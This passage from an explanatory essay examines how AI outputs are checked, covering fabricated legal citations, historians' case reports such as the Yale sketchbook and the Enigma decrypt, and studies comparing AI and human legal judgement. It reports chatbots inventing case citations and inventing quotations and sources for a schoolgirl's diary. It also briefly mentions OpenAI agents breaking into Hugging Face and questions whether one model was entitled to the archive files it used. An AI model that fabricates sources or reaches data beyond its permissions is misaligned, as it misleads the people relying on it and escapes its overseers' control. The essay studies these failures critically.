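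The growth may now be slowing. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first part of the fourth. He attributes the slowdown mostly to better AI models and tools. The recent figures may still rise, because he has evidently kept finding older cases. Subtracting the four figures from the total leaves 944 cases from before 2026, over 200 more than the count at the end of 2025.

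Charlotin's count also includes only decisions in which a court dealt with AI-invented material, and he points out that the number of fake citations in filings must be larger. Invented cases are the easiest error to prove, so a brief that misdescribes real cases is less likely to get into the database. If AI systems now invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, the count would fall faster than the number of misleading briefs.

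A count of cases also doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants wrote with AI. Liu and colleagues estimated one kind of error rate by asking eight generations of ChatGPT's free models to draft legal documents. About 25% of the case citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were invented or had the wrong name. This fell to 1.2% for a mid-2024 GPT-4o model but was back up to 6.6% for GPT-5.1. The researchers didn't count real cases that failed to support the point they were cited for, so the full error rates were probably higher.

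### What a passed check is worth

A reader who sees that a citation has passed an AI check wants to know how likely it is to be wrong anyway. This depends on three numbers. Let *e* be the share of citations that were wrong before the check, *r* the check's recall, and *f* its false-alarm rate, meaning the share of sound citations that it flags. The wrong citations that pass make up e(1 − r) of the total, and the sound ones that pass make up (1 − e)(1 − f). So the probability that a citation is wrong, given that it passed, is:

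P(error | passed) = e(1 − r) / [e(1 − r) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

The table shows what would happen to 1,000 citations if 10% were wrong and the check flagged 5% of the sound ones. It compares a recall of 84%, which GPT-5 achieved on misrepresented cases in the blog post, with a recall of 20% for a kind of error that the check usually misses. The 10%, 5% and 20% figures are illustrative.

| | Recall of 84% | Recall of 20% |
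|---|---|---|
| Wrong citations that the check flags | 84 | 20 |
| Wrong citations that pass | 16 | 80 |
| Sound citations that the check flags | 45 | 45 |
| Sound citations that pass | 855 | 855 |
| Chance that a passed citation is wrong | 16 / 871 = 1.8% | 80 / 935 = 8.6% |

A pass cuts the chance of an error from 10% to 1.8% when recall is high, but only to 8.6% when recall is low. The "passed" label is the same in both cases, so to interpret it, readers need to know the recall for the particular kind of error they are worried about.

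If all 30 citations in a brief pass the stronger check, and each independently has a 1.8% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 43%. With the weaker check, it is about 93%. So even after a clean report, a lawyer may still need to read the few cases on which the argument depends.

The false-alarm rate of 5% is optimistic. LePhantomCite's figures for GPT-5 imply a rate closer to 40%, if each flag concerned a different citation. With a recall of 84%, that higher rate raises the chance that a passed citation is wrong only from 1.8% to 2.9%. But the check would then flag 444 of the 1,000 citations instead of 129, and someone would have to review them all. False alarms therefore do little to make passed citations less reliable, but they can make the check too much work to use, or teach people to ignore its warnings.

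Running the same check twice may add little. Suppose a lawyer uses an AI checker before filing and corrects every error it finds, and the court then runs the brief through the same checker. If the checker missed errors at random, a second pass would reduce the remaining 1.8% to about 0.3%. If it missed them because it can't detect errors of that kind, it will miss them again. The court would do better to use a different checker, or to have a clerk read some of the cases.

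All these calculations require a figure for recall. Researchers can measure recall for wrong page numbers and reversed decisions, but not for an AI system's reading of a disputed statute, because experts wouldn't agree on which readings were wrong.

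## Case reports from historical research

Researchers who audit citations need a list of known errors. A historian who gives an AI system an unsolved question has no such list, and usually publishes an account of a single case instead. How much the account proves depends on what the historian could check the system's answer against.

### The Yale sketchbook

In 2020 Yale University bought an anonymous sketchbook of an 1808 journey from Montreal to Fort William, a fur-trading post on Lake Superior, and back. Mark Humphries, a historian at Wilfrid Laurier University in Ontario, later found it in Yale's library catalogue and spent many hours trying to work out who had made it. In *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* (2026), Humphries describes giving the problem to an OpenAI model he was testing before its release. He chose this problem because he thought it was impossible to solve.

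The book has 84 pages, 34 of them with drawings or watercolours. Most of the pictures have short captions, but only three have dates. The first shows the coast of Newfoundland from a passing ship, so the artist had probably come from overseas that spring. A picture of Chaudière Falls, in what is now Ottawa, is dated 8 June. The handwriting is distinctive, with long-tailed d's that curl back around the whole word. None of this identifies anyone, since thousands of people travelled the same route in the early nineteenth century.

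Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra identifies author of 1808 album in 22 minutes* (2026) gives the main steps of the search:

1. The model studied the pictures and searched historical records for people who could have made the journey.
2. It found an entry for 6 June 1808 in the diary of Joseph Frobisher, a Montreal fur trader. The Viscount of Chabot had left for the interior with two other men, William McGillivray and William McKay.
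3. It proposed Chabot as the artist. He was a French aristocrat who had served in the British Army and spent part of 1808 in Canada, and his dates fitted those in the sketchbook.
4. In a footnote to a 2014 doctoral thesis by the historian Juliette Reboul, it found a mention of a diary that Chabot had kept on the journey. The diary survived on microfilm, with copies at Cleveland State University in the United States. The model predicted that it would prove the attribution.
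5. Humphries ordered reproductions and compared them with the sketchbook.

The model's part took 22 minutes, which doesn't include the time Humphries spent getting the diary and reading it.

The dates and places in the diary matched those in the sketchbook. But McGillivray and McKay set out with Chabot and would have been in many of the same places on the same days, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems. The entry for 18 June is much stronger evidence for Chabot in particular. He wrote that he had reached Fort St Joseph, a British post on Lake Huron, and added "I made a sketch". He described the same view of the fort that appears on one of the Yale pages.

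Another traveller could have drawn the fort from the same spot, but the captions in the sketchbook also seem to be in Chabot's handwriting. Geekweek Interia's *Tajemnica sprzed 200 lat rozwiązana w 22 minuty. AI zidentyfikowała autora szkicownika* (2026), a Polish report, notes that the two hands looked identical to Humphries. (The report wrongly places Reboul's footnote in Humphries's own thesis.) Humphries doesn't claim to be an expert, and he was hoping for a match. A palaeographer could do a fairer test by comparing the captions with samples from several travellers without knowing which was Chabot's. Even so, the handwriting and the entry about Fort St Joseph together make a strong case.

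Yale's records may take longer to change. According to 凤凰网科技's *历史学家用AI查明200年匿名素描本作者，称AI仍有局限、自己对它很矛盾* (2026), a Chinese account of Humphries's interview with Business Insider, a Yale librarian welcomed the finding but the university had not yet acted on it. Until it does, a program that checks attributions against the Yale catalogue will find no support for the right answer.

### Predicting what an unread document contains

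Frobisher's entry is a good citation. The diary exists, the date is right, and the entry supports the claim that Chabot was on the route. But the model had many names to choose from. Humphries said the documents it consulted mentioned hundreds of people.

Suppose, for illustration, that 300 wrong names each have a 2% chance of fitting the sketchbook's dates and places by coincidence. About six of them will fit, as well as the right one. A model that stops at the first fitting name it finds has roughly one chance in seven of being right, and it will have a genuine citation even if the name is wrong.

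An unread diary is a harder test because the model has to choose the name first. If Chabot was the wrong man, his diary could easily show it. The handwriting might be different, or he might be somewhere else on a day when the artist was at Chaudière Falls. Suppose the right man's diary would certainly match the sketchbook and a wrong man's would match only one time in 100. A match then raises the probability that the model is right from 14% to 94%:

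P(right | match) = (1/7 × 1) / (1/7 × 1 + 6/7 × 0.01) ≈ 0.94

One in 100 is probably too high for the wrong candidates, because the diary mentions a sketch of the same fort from the same angle.

Archives are full of documents that hardly anyone has read. A prediction about what one of them contains can be wrong, as a prediction in physics can. Checking predictions against the document also makes invention less useful, because a plausible historical context doesn't change what is on the microfilm.

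The test wasn't perfect. The footnote had already mentioned that Chabot kept a diary of the journey, which gave some reason to expect the dates to match. As Humphries describes it, the model also predicted only that the diary would prove its hypothesis. A prediction that Chabot would mention drawing at Fort St Joseph in mid-June would have been easier to get wrong, and so more impressive when it came true.

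Humphries gave the same problem to Claude Fable 5.2, a rival model from Anthropic. Radar Digital reports that the Claude model also named Chabot, in about 35 minutes, but did not find the diary. Its answer was just as correct, but a historian with only that answer would have had no good way to tell it from a plausible mistake. The agreement between the two models adds little evidence, because they were probably searching the same online sources.

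### Two people who already knew

Two people had already done what the model did when Humphries, in his original post, thought it unlikely that a human could replicate it. A day later he told Business Insider that a person could have done it, although checking hundreds of names might have taken years.

Humphries (2026) reports in *The Implications of Fast History* that Abe Zettek, the curator at Fort William Historical Park, got in touch after reading the post. Zettek and a colleague, Shawn Patterson, had identified Chabot two years earlier while working on a museum exhibit. Zettek later found the diary too. The exhibit could only be seen in person, and Zettek and Patterson had put nothing about the discovery online.

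Their unpublished result happened to serve as a withheld answer, because two people knew it before the model was asked and neither the model nor Humphries had access to it. It is probably the best evidence in the case after the diary.

The two searches weren't completely separate. Humphries had unknowingly prompted Zettek and Patterson's search in January 2023, when he sent Parks Canada a copy of the drawing of Fort St Joseph. He calls their research process remarkably similar to the model's. If both searches relied on the same documents, a mistake in those documents could have led both to the wrong answer. But nobody had told Zettek and Patterson the name, so their agreement with the model is still good evidence.

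Some readers objected that finding the maker of a sketchbook isn't typical of what historians do. Humphries replies that Zettek, a professional public historian, was working on the same problem as part of his job, so it must be at least one type of work historians do. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the problem was artificial, but it doesn't support Humphries's earlier, broader claim that the example represents the whole historical research process.

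The question had one correct answer, and a document could confirm it. Other questions about the same sketchbook are harder to check. Chabot, a former soldier, drew the fortifications at Chambly and labelled the buildings at Fort St Joseph. A historian could argue that he was surveying British defences, or that he was a tourist drawing what he saw. The diary might settle this if Chabot explained in it why he made the drawings. If he didn't, historians could read all of it and still disagree, as White would expect.

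Humphries also compares his critics to the mathematicians who dismissed AI's first solutions to Paul Erdős's problems as untypical of serious mathematics. Harder results followed, but he accepts that history may not develop in the same way. A good reason why it might not is that a proof checker works on hard theorems as well as easy ones, while there are fewer ways to check an answer about why someone drew a fort than about who drew it.

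### An account book that adds up

Before he tried the sketchbook, Humphries asked the same model to correct a transcription of the daybook of Shipboy & Henry, a record of daily transactions. The transcription had 8,002 rows, taken from 353 images of handwritten pages. The model checked it in a few hours using the book's own arithmetic, since each quantity times its price should equal the amount charged, and the amounts should add up to the totals.

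The method is easiest to see in an invented page. A shilling (s) was worth 12 pence (d), and a pound was worth 20 shillings.

| Item | Quantity | Price | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloth | 7 yards | 3s 4d | £1 3s 4d |
| Rum | 2 gallons | 4s 6d | 9s 0d |
| Nails | 5 pounds | 8d | 3s 4d |
| Total | | | £1 15s 8d |

If the transcription has 1 yard of cloth instead of 7, the amount should be only 3s 4d, which doesn't match the amount in the row. If it leaves out the nails, the remaining amounts add up to £1 12s 4d, which is 3s 4d short of the total. A program can find both mistakes without using the original page, even though a missing line is usually one of the hardest errors to detect.

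The arithmetic can't detect every mistake. If the transcription gives the wrong customer's name, or has "pails" instead of "nails", the sums still work. The merchant's clerk may also have made mistakes. If he wrote 9s 6d for the rum, the transcription should say 9s 6d, even if changing it to 9s would make the sum work. When a sum fails, someone has to look at the image to see whether the clerk or the transcriber made the mistake.

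Humphries had tried the task with two earlier models, and neither did it as thoroughly. He says GPT-6.2 Astra's prose could be strange but the underlying work was "always sound". This is the impression of an experienced user who had checked some of the work. To estimate an error rate, someone would have to compare a random sample of the 8,002 rows with the images, including the names and goods that the sums don't cover.

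### Problems with a definite solution

Both of Humphries's tasks had an unusually good check. The historian Benjamin Breen thinks that people should look for such tasks deliberately. Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, lists five questions to ask about a problem before giving it to an AI system:

- Have experts already identified it as a problem that needs solving?
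- Is all the necessary data digitised and accessible?
- Does it suit the models' strengths, such as work in several languages, advanced mathematics, or long searches across different subjects?
- Would writing a custom program help to solve it?
- Can someone clearly prove or disprove a proposed solution?

Breen considers the last question the most important. He suspects it helps explain why AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics and not in the humanities.

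The Yale sketchbook case meets most of these criteria but not the one about digitised data, because the decisive diary was on microfilm. The model succeeded anyway because it found an online footnote that led to the diary. An AI system may need full digitisation to finish the work alone, but a historian willing to order copies can manage with less.

Codes meet the criteria best. Breen's main example is a German army message of 10 July 1941, enciphered on the Enigma machine. All attempts to break it had failed until GPT-6 Astra succeeded. A rough calculation shows that any wrong setting is very unlikely to produce readable German. A standard army Enigma had about 1.6 × 10²⁰ possible settings. There are about 10¹⁴¹ possible strings of 100 letters, but if each letter of ordinary German carries about 1.5 bits of information, only around 10⁴⁵ of those strings are meaningful. If wrong settings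 produce roughly random letters, the expected number that would turn a 100-letter message into meaningful German is about 10⁻⁷⁶. Anyone who has the setting can decipher the message on an Enigma machine, or a simulation of one, and read the result.

How the model reached its result is much less clear. Frode Weierud, a researcher on the history of cryptology, had posted a note in July 2026 about collections of wartime radio messages in the German Federal Archives, some enciphered and some in plain text. Many matched messages on his own list. The model apparently found this note, and Breen thinks noticing what information was available mattered more than the codebreaking. Weierud confirmed that the model had given correct references to two archive files. But the files weren't on his website, and he could not tell whether the model had got into the archive's digital collections or found copies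 elsewhere.

Even if the decrypt is right, a historian who wants to publish it needs to know which copy of the files the model used, whether that copy is complete, and whether the model was allowed to see it. The case reminded Breen of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Weierud's remarks don't show that anything similar happened here, but they do show that a person can fully verify a result without being able to explain where the evidence came from.

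Breen also asked GPT-6 Astra about *Liber Loagaeth*, a book that the Elizabethan occultist John Dee believed angels had dictated through his associate Edward Kelley. Some people have suspected a hidden code. The model concluded that there isn't one and that the text is almost entirely nonsense syllables. Breen finds this believable because Kelley was "pretty clearly a charlatan".

He may well be right, but there is no check comparable to the Enigma decrypt. A readable message would prove that the book contains a code, but failing to find one shows only that the methods the model tried didn't work. This verdict therefore has the same weakness as ChatGPT's denial that Goebbels ever mentioned *Der Giftpilz*. Kelley's reputation was already a reason to expect nonsense before the model did any work.

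The model also compared repetition in the text with dates in Dee's diary, and concluded that Kelley grew lazier after a certain date and repeated himself more. Anyone can repeat the count, but illness or a change in how the two men worked could also explain the increase in repetition.

In Breen's third case, GPT-6 Astra identified the French alchemical text from which Isaac Newton had freely translated a passage into Latin. Someone who reads both languages can compare the passages and judge whether they match. The more freely Newton translated, the more judgement this takes. The reader also has to consider whether both passages come from some third text, as textual critics do when two manuscripts agree.

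Breen says only that the identification "seems" to be new. His caution is sensible, because a search for earlier publications can't show that nobody has already made the discovery. The identification of Chabot also seemed new until Zettek wrote to Humphries.

### Lines that the model leaves out

Jesús Sanjurjo, a historian of slavery, has spent a year reading the prison registers of colonial Havana with an AI model. The registers fill twelve volumes and tens of thousands of pages, and list each prisoner's name, age, legal condition, alleged offence and fate. They have no totals that could be used to detect a missing line. One researcher works on the registers in Havana and three in Glasgow.

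The model reads the handwriting quickly and mostly accurately. *The Machine's Silences* (Sanjurjo, 2026) reports that the model's typical error is to leave something out, such as a note in the margin, a second offence or the line recording a prisoner's death. Checks that start from the transcription miss these omissions, because every word in it can be correct. For example, a transcription might include a man's arrest for theft but leave out the register's record that he later died of fever.

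The team therefore has each page read twice, independently. It records confidence for each field, such as age or offence, and keeps what is on the page separate from what someone has inferred. It also logs every correction. People make the decisions that would change what a record means, together with the colleagues in Havana who know the books best.

Double readings could also help to estimate how much the model misses. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. Suppose the first reading of a volume finds 90 marginal notes, the second finds 80, and 72 appear in both. If the readings are independent, the estimated total is:

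N ≈ (90 × 80) / 72 = 100

The two readings found 98 notes between them, and the formula estimates a total of 100, so about two are still missing. But the estimate is too low if both readings tend to miss the same notes. If there are 20 more in pencil too faint for either reading to detect, the real total is 120 and the formula still gives 100. Two readings by one model are likely to miss the same notes. A person who reads even a small sample of pages closely would be a better check.

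Sanjurjo's team found a different kind of distortion when it asked models to write short biographies of the prisoners. The biographies kept turning into stories of adversity, effort and redemption, even when the team changed the instructions. The registers record repeat offences, transfers and fever, but rarely redemption. White thought that historians impose such plots on the past. Here the documents are good enough to show that the plot is false in many individual cases, because a prisoner who reoffended and died in custody did not redeem himself in any obvious way. Nobody has measured how far the models distort records of this kind.

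### Sources that are not online

Jordan Sand, a historian of Japan at Georgetown University, asked chatbots a question about a source they could not have found online. *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine* (Sand, 2026) describes the diary of Setsuko S., a 16-year-old schoolgirl who wrote about the Battle of Saipan in 1944. Her family printed it privately in 2019. Sand translated one paragraph for his students, and a strange misquotation in a student's paper made him wonder whether an AI system had obtained it.

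He asked three systems what Setsuko had written about Saipan:

| System | Answer |
|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | She was a typist for a company on Saipan, and her diary moved from pride to disillusionment |
| ChatGPT | Several lines of invented quotation |
| DeepSeek | It knew of no public record of the diary |

Setsuko was never on Saipan. She was at school in the Japanese countryside and working in an aircraft factory, and she read about the battle in a newspaper more than a month after it ended. She was not disillusioned, and hoped to be as strong as the Japanese women who had killed themselves there. When Sand asked Gemini and ChatGPT for sources, they added more invented details.

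Gemini's answer included a line about the beginning of "our cave life", which Sand traced to an unidentified soldier's diary that popular accounts often quote. From this he argues more widely that chatbots fall back on the most popular sources and so drown out unusual voices, which he calls the lowest common denominator problem. Most English pages that connect Japan with Saipan are about the battle, so Gemini put Setsuko in the battle and gave her the feelings that readers expect. A historian who used this answer would miss what Sand values in Setsuko's diary, which is that it shows how a girl far from the fighting learned about it through propaganda.

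Sand's test doesn't support his further suggestion that invention is fundamental to the design of these systems, as he partly recognises. He asked about one diary, and DeepSeek gave the right answer. He also didn't require the systems to quote a passage that he could look up. If he had, they would have had nothing to quote, and a program given the printed book could have exposed the invented lines.

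His argument about popular sources is stronger, and the Yale sketchbook is only a partial counterexample. Chabot's diary wasn't online either, but a historian had mentioned it in a thesis that was. Setsuko's diary seems to have had no such mention. AI systems may therefore be good at finding neglected documents that a scholar has already noted, but of little use for finding documents that nobody has catalogued. Chabot was a viscount who travelled with prominent fur traders, and other people wrote down where he went. Most of the prisoners in Havana appear only in the registers, which a model could read only because Yaimara Izaguirre, the team's researcher there, photographed them page by page.

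### What did the checking

The cases differ more in their checks than in how impressive the answers sound.

| Case | What did the checking | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Account book | Its own arithmetic | A wrong name or item |
| Enigma message | The decrypt | Where the model got the archive files |
| Yale sketchbook | A diary the model had not read, and two researchers who had reached the same name | An error in documents that both searches used |
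| Newton's translation | A comparison of the Latin with the French | A third text behind both, or an earlier discovery |
| Dee's book | Nothing that could rule out a code | A code that the model failed to find |
| Havana registers | A second reading, and historians who know the books | A line that both readings left out |
| Setsuko's diary | Sand's printed copy | Nothing important here, but few readers own the book |

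None of these accounts gives an error rate. Suppose 100 historians each give a model one hard question, the model gets five right, and only those five historians write about it. Readers would see the same five successes if only ten historians had tried and the model had got five right. They couldn't tell from the published accounts whether the model was wrong 95% or 50% of the time.

Humphries and Breen are more open than this example suggests. Humphries names models that did worse, and Breen reports that he found no code in Dee's book. But neither tried to count every attempt. Even if the sketchbook had been the only question anyone asked, one success would be weak evidence about the next question, because a model that is right only 10% of the time could also have answered it correctly.

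The selection also affects what kinds of question appear in the case reports. Breen recommends problems with a clear solution, and Humphries wanted a bounded one. That is good advice for someone hoping to make a discovery, but it leaves out questions of motive or significance.

Zettek and Patterson's unpublished work suggests a better test. Museums and archives must hold many identifications made by their staff and never put online. If curators supplied 100 of them in advance, researchers could give the questions to a model and publish every result. A score of 80 out of 100 would put the true success rate on such questions between about 71% and 87%, with 95% confidence. The set should also include questions like Sand's, where a curator knows the answer but no online source could lead to it. The right response to those is "I can't tell", and a model that names somebody should lose marks.

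## Comparisons of AI and human judgement on legal meaning and moral questions

Researchers assess how well an AI system handles disputed contracts and moral dilemmas by comparing its answers with people's. Nobody could supply a set of correct answers for these questions, as curators could supply 100 for a test about unsigned sketchbooks, because people in such disputes can read the same text and still disagree about what it means or what is right.

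Widespread agreement can settle what a word ordinarily means, but not whether something is just. American courts often look for a word's ordinary meaning, which is how ordinary speakers of English would understand it. If nearly all of them would call a car's satnav an "accessory", then it is an accessory in the ordinary sense. During a Supreme Court hearing, Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that polling 100 ordinary speakers would probably be the most useful way to settle such questions. A poll about whether a punishment is just would show only what people believe, and they could all be wrong, as most people in many societies were when they accepted slavery.

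Even for ordinary meaning, checking whether an AI system's answer matches the majority's ignores how divided people are. Suppose 55 people out of 100 think an insurance policy covers a loss and 45 think it doesn't. An AI system that answers "covered" gets the same mark as it would if the split were 99 to 1, though a court might want to treat the two cases very differently.

### A trampoline in the back garden

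In 2024 a federal appeals court considered whether a landscaper's insurance covered a claim over a child's injury on an in-ground trampoline he had installed. One of the judges, Kevin Newsom, asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026) quotes the reply, which defined it as "the process of altering the visible features of an area of land" for aesthetic or practical purposes. The examples included planting trees and installing paths, fences and water features. When asked about the trampoline, ChatGPT replied that installing one could be part of landscaping.

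The court decided the case, *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, on other grounds, but Newsom described his experiment in a separate opinion. Kieffaber (2026) calls it the "Deep Blue moment for law", after the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov.

Newsom mainly argued that language models learn from "a mind-bogglingly enormous amount of raw data", from novels to comment threads, and so can predict how people ordinarily use words. He also thought chatbots could make judges more open about their methods. Judges who quote a dictionary rarely explain why they chose that definition over another, whereas he could publish his questions and the chatbots' answers. Surveys of the public are a good alternative in principle, but judges seldom have the time or money for them.

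He saw problems too. Some Americans call a knitted cap a "toboggan", but when he asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning, the answer covered only the sledge. In a later case, about whether a robber who threatens someone with a gun has "physically restrained" them, he described the models more modestly, as an aid alongside dictionaries.

The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman made a broader case for such methods in *Generative Interpretation* (2024), an article about contracts. They argue that a model can be useful without being perfectly accurate, as long as it is harder to misuse than the alternatives. This standard is sensible because judges can already choose whichever dictionary supports the result they want.

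Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, doubt Newsom's argument about training data. The data includes people using words in the ordinary way, but also dictionaries, textbooks and forum discussions about what words mean. They think a model asked for a definition is probably imitating these discussions and reference works. If so, a judge who consults a chatbot as an alternative to dictionaries may get a summary of several of them. The toboggan answer fits this explanation, since the training data very likely included people who use the word for a hat.

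Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, argue that treating a model's answer as empirical evidence would not make judging more objective. The judge still chooses which word to ask about and how to phrase the question, and the phrasing can change the answer.

### Rewording the question

If a model's answer reflects ordinary meaning, it shouldn't depend on trivial changes in the question. Purushothama and colleagues tested this with 138 short insurance disputes, which other researchers led by Brandon Waldon had written from real policies. In each dispute, a policy defines a type of cover, somebody suffers a loss, and the question is whether the policy covers it. Purushothama's team put each dispute to 15 models in nine wordings. One asked whether the person was covered, "yes or no", another reversed the options to "no or yes", and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that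 the person was not covered.

Models gave the same answer to all nine wordings of the question in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. When asked a plain "yes or no" question, three models each gave the same answer to every dispute, so they can't have been responding to the facts. One 70-billion-parameter version of Llama changed its rate of "covered" answers by 46 percentage points when the researchers added "not" to the statement it was supposed to agree with.

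GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, was more consistent than the overall result suggests. It gave the same answer to all nine wordings on only five of the 138 disputes, but to at least seven wordings on 125 of them. Some of the wordings would also confuse people, such as "Do you disagree that John is not covered?", which the people who judged the same disputes were never asked. Still, when the researchers set aside the four most disruptive wordings, the models gave the same answer to all the remaining ones only a third of the time.

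Two other studies had already found the same weakness in different ways. Waldon and colleagues edited Newsom's questions about "landscaping" and "physically restrained" until the models gave the opposite answer. Jonathan Choi, a law professor, had an AI model paraphrase each of five contract disputes from Arbel and Hoffman's work 2,000 times. A follow-up by Petersen and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.

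| Test | Disputes | How the wording changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waldon and colleagues | 2 | Edits chosen to reverse the answer | The researchers got the opposite answer |
| Choi | 5 | 2,000 AI-written paraphrases of each | Answers varied considerably across models and methods |
| Purushothama and colleagues | 138 | Nine fixed wordings | All nine answers agreed in 9 of 2,070 combinations |
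| Petersen and colleagues | Based on the same disputes | Fewer fixed wordings | GPT-5 was fairly stable when it reasoned before answering |

Waldon's test shows that a determined lawyer could search for a prompt that gives a favourable answer, but because the edits were chosen to cause trouble, it doesn't show how often an honest judge would go wrong. The other tests are better evidence about that. The result for GPT-5 suggests that sensitivity to wording may be temporary. But Petersen and colleagues found that even GPT-5's answers did not match people's closely enough, so an answer that stays the same when the wording changes can still be wrong.

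### Matching ordinary readers

Purushothama and colleagues compared AI judgements with a survey in which more than 1,300 American English speakers had judged the same disputes, about 30 people for each. GPT-4 predicted the majority's view 83% of the time. This is a best case, because the researchers used the survey answers to choose the minimum probability that counted as "covered". A program that always answered "covered" would have been right 61% of the time.

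A perfect score may not have been possible. If 60% of the public would call a loss covered, a random sample of 30 people will still produce a majority for "not covered" about 10% of the time. The sample majority is least reliable on close questions, which are the most likely to reach a court.

Purushothama and colleagues think that an error in one case out of six defeats the purpose of the tool. Eric Martínez got almost the same figure but drew a much more favourable conclusion. In disputes from real court cases, GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople 78% of the time, or 83% where they had a clear majority view. Judges and lawyers often disagreed with laypeople too, and Martínez concluded that the models could track ordinary opinion at least as well as the court.

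Martínez's comparison is the relevant one for a judge choosing between a chatbot and their own intuition. But the judge also needs to be able to tell when the chatbot is wrong, and its confidence may not help with that. In one of the insurance disputes, a sculptor fills her bath with paint and the bath cracks. Her policy covers damage from an "escape of water", defined as a sudden flow of water from an internal source. Only 17% of people thought she was covered, presumably because paint isn't water, but GPT-4 was almost certain that she was.

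The question may have misled the model. The researchers had asked the models to consider only how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source", and a bath plainly is one. The dispute is about the word "water", which the question didn't mention. A judge could easily make the same mistake, since anyone who asks about one term has already decided that the case depends on it.

Many legal rules refer instead to what a reasonable person would do. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026) reports on a study by Christopher Buccafusco, Emily Wenger and Nirav Patel, who compared chatbots' judgements of reasonableness with people's. The chatbots did well in some areas but showed worrying trends. Agreement with a survey proves less here than it does for ordinary meaning, because most people can behave unreasonably. A court can find speeding careless even if nearly every driver on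 the road does it.

### The same appeal before a model and 31 judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had already given to 31 US federal judges. According to Rapoport, who co-wrote a commentary on the study, the model and the judges worked from the same facts, briefs and summaries of the statute and the lower court's opinion.

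The packet came in four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. On a strict view of law, only precedent should affect the outcome of these two factors. GPT-4o's decisions followed this pattern closely, as law students' decisions had in an earlier run of the experiment. The defendant's character influenced the professional judges much more than precedent did. However, each version went to only about eight of the 31 judges, so a few votes could have changed the size of these effects.

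Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. For example, they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and told it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

GPT-4o did better than the judges if the right decision is always the one that precedent requires, but worse if experienced judges rightly soften the law in some cases. According to a newspaper column quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, the result shows either the fallibility of human judges or "their superior wisdom". The experiment can't show which of these is correct.

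Posner and Saran had Claude write a summary of their paper, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), and edited it lightly. Claude suggested that AI could be particularly valuable in cases where strict rules are desirable and emotion might cloud judgement. Posner and Saran kept the sentence but added, in brackets, that they doubted there were many such cases. A reader who checked Claude's sentence against the experiment's results would have found nothing wrong, because the disagreement was about what the results imply for real courts.

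*How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, reports a second experiment, which Eric Posner described in a 2026 lecture. Human judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law should apply to a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes. This is better evidence in favour of the models, because mixing up the facts is an error on any theory of judging. But Posner pointed out that law students also apply rules rigidly, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

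Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, found the same rigidity in a much larger study. They compared three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the rules against the justice of the particular case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and ignored the law when told to do justice. They became somewhat less rigid when asked to predict what a judge would do, but were still far more rigid than people.

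In *Riggs v. Palmer*, Dworkin's favourite example, a model given the first instruction might have let the murderer inherit his grandfather's money, and one given the second might have ignored the will. The second would have reached the court's result without the legal principle that justified it. The models in these experiments are now old, and newer ones may weigh the two better. Katz and Zamir propose their method partly for testing future models on questions with no demonstrably correct answer.

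They also found much less random variation in the models' decisions than in people's. This is usually an advantage, since two people with identical cases should get the same result. But if 60 judges out of 100 would allow a certain appeal and 40 would refuse it, a perfectly consistent model would allow every such appeal, and the record would not show the disagreement. In the United States, conflicting lower-court decisions are one of the main reasons the Supreme Court takes up a question.

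Posner adds that a model can give plausible legal reasons that did not produce its decision. He acknowledges that the same is true of judges, but a judge belongs to an institution in which others can respond. For close calls he would prefer a person, even one who decides at random, "so we can argue about it."

A federal appeals court expressed a similar view in February 2026, after a trial judge told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had used AI as an aid in an election case. The court repeated a senator's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", in a passage reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI in Court* (2026).

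### Answers that people prefer

Some studies ask people which answer is better instead of comparing decisions. *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026) describes one in which 16 law professors wrote answers to 40 questions about contract law, then compared answers without knowing which came from colleagues and which from a language model. They preferred the AI's answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons.

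This result is impressive because the professors knew the subject and had no obvious reason to favour a machine. But the 75% is how often they preferred the AI's answer, not how often that answer was correct. Both answers in a comparison could have been right, and the professor may have preferred the clearer explanation. Clarity matters a great deal in a tutor, but less to someone deciding whether to sue.

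Moral advice is harder to assess because raters have no settled law to compare it with. In 2025, the psychologist Danica Dillion and colleagues asked Americans to rate advice from GPT-4o and from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

In this study, "correct" means that readers thought the advice was correct. They would rate advice highly if it fitted beliefs they already held, whether or not those beliefs were true, and a good ethicist sometimes has to tell people what they don't want to hear. The study shows that GPT-4o can write advice that readers respect as much as a well-known philosopher's. It doesn't show how often the advice is right, which is what Hills's Eleanor needed to know about the friend she was wondering whether to trust about eating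 meat.

### Scoring the reasons

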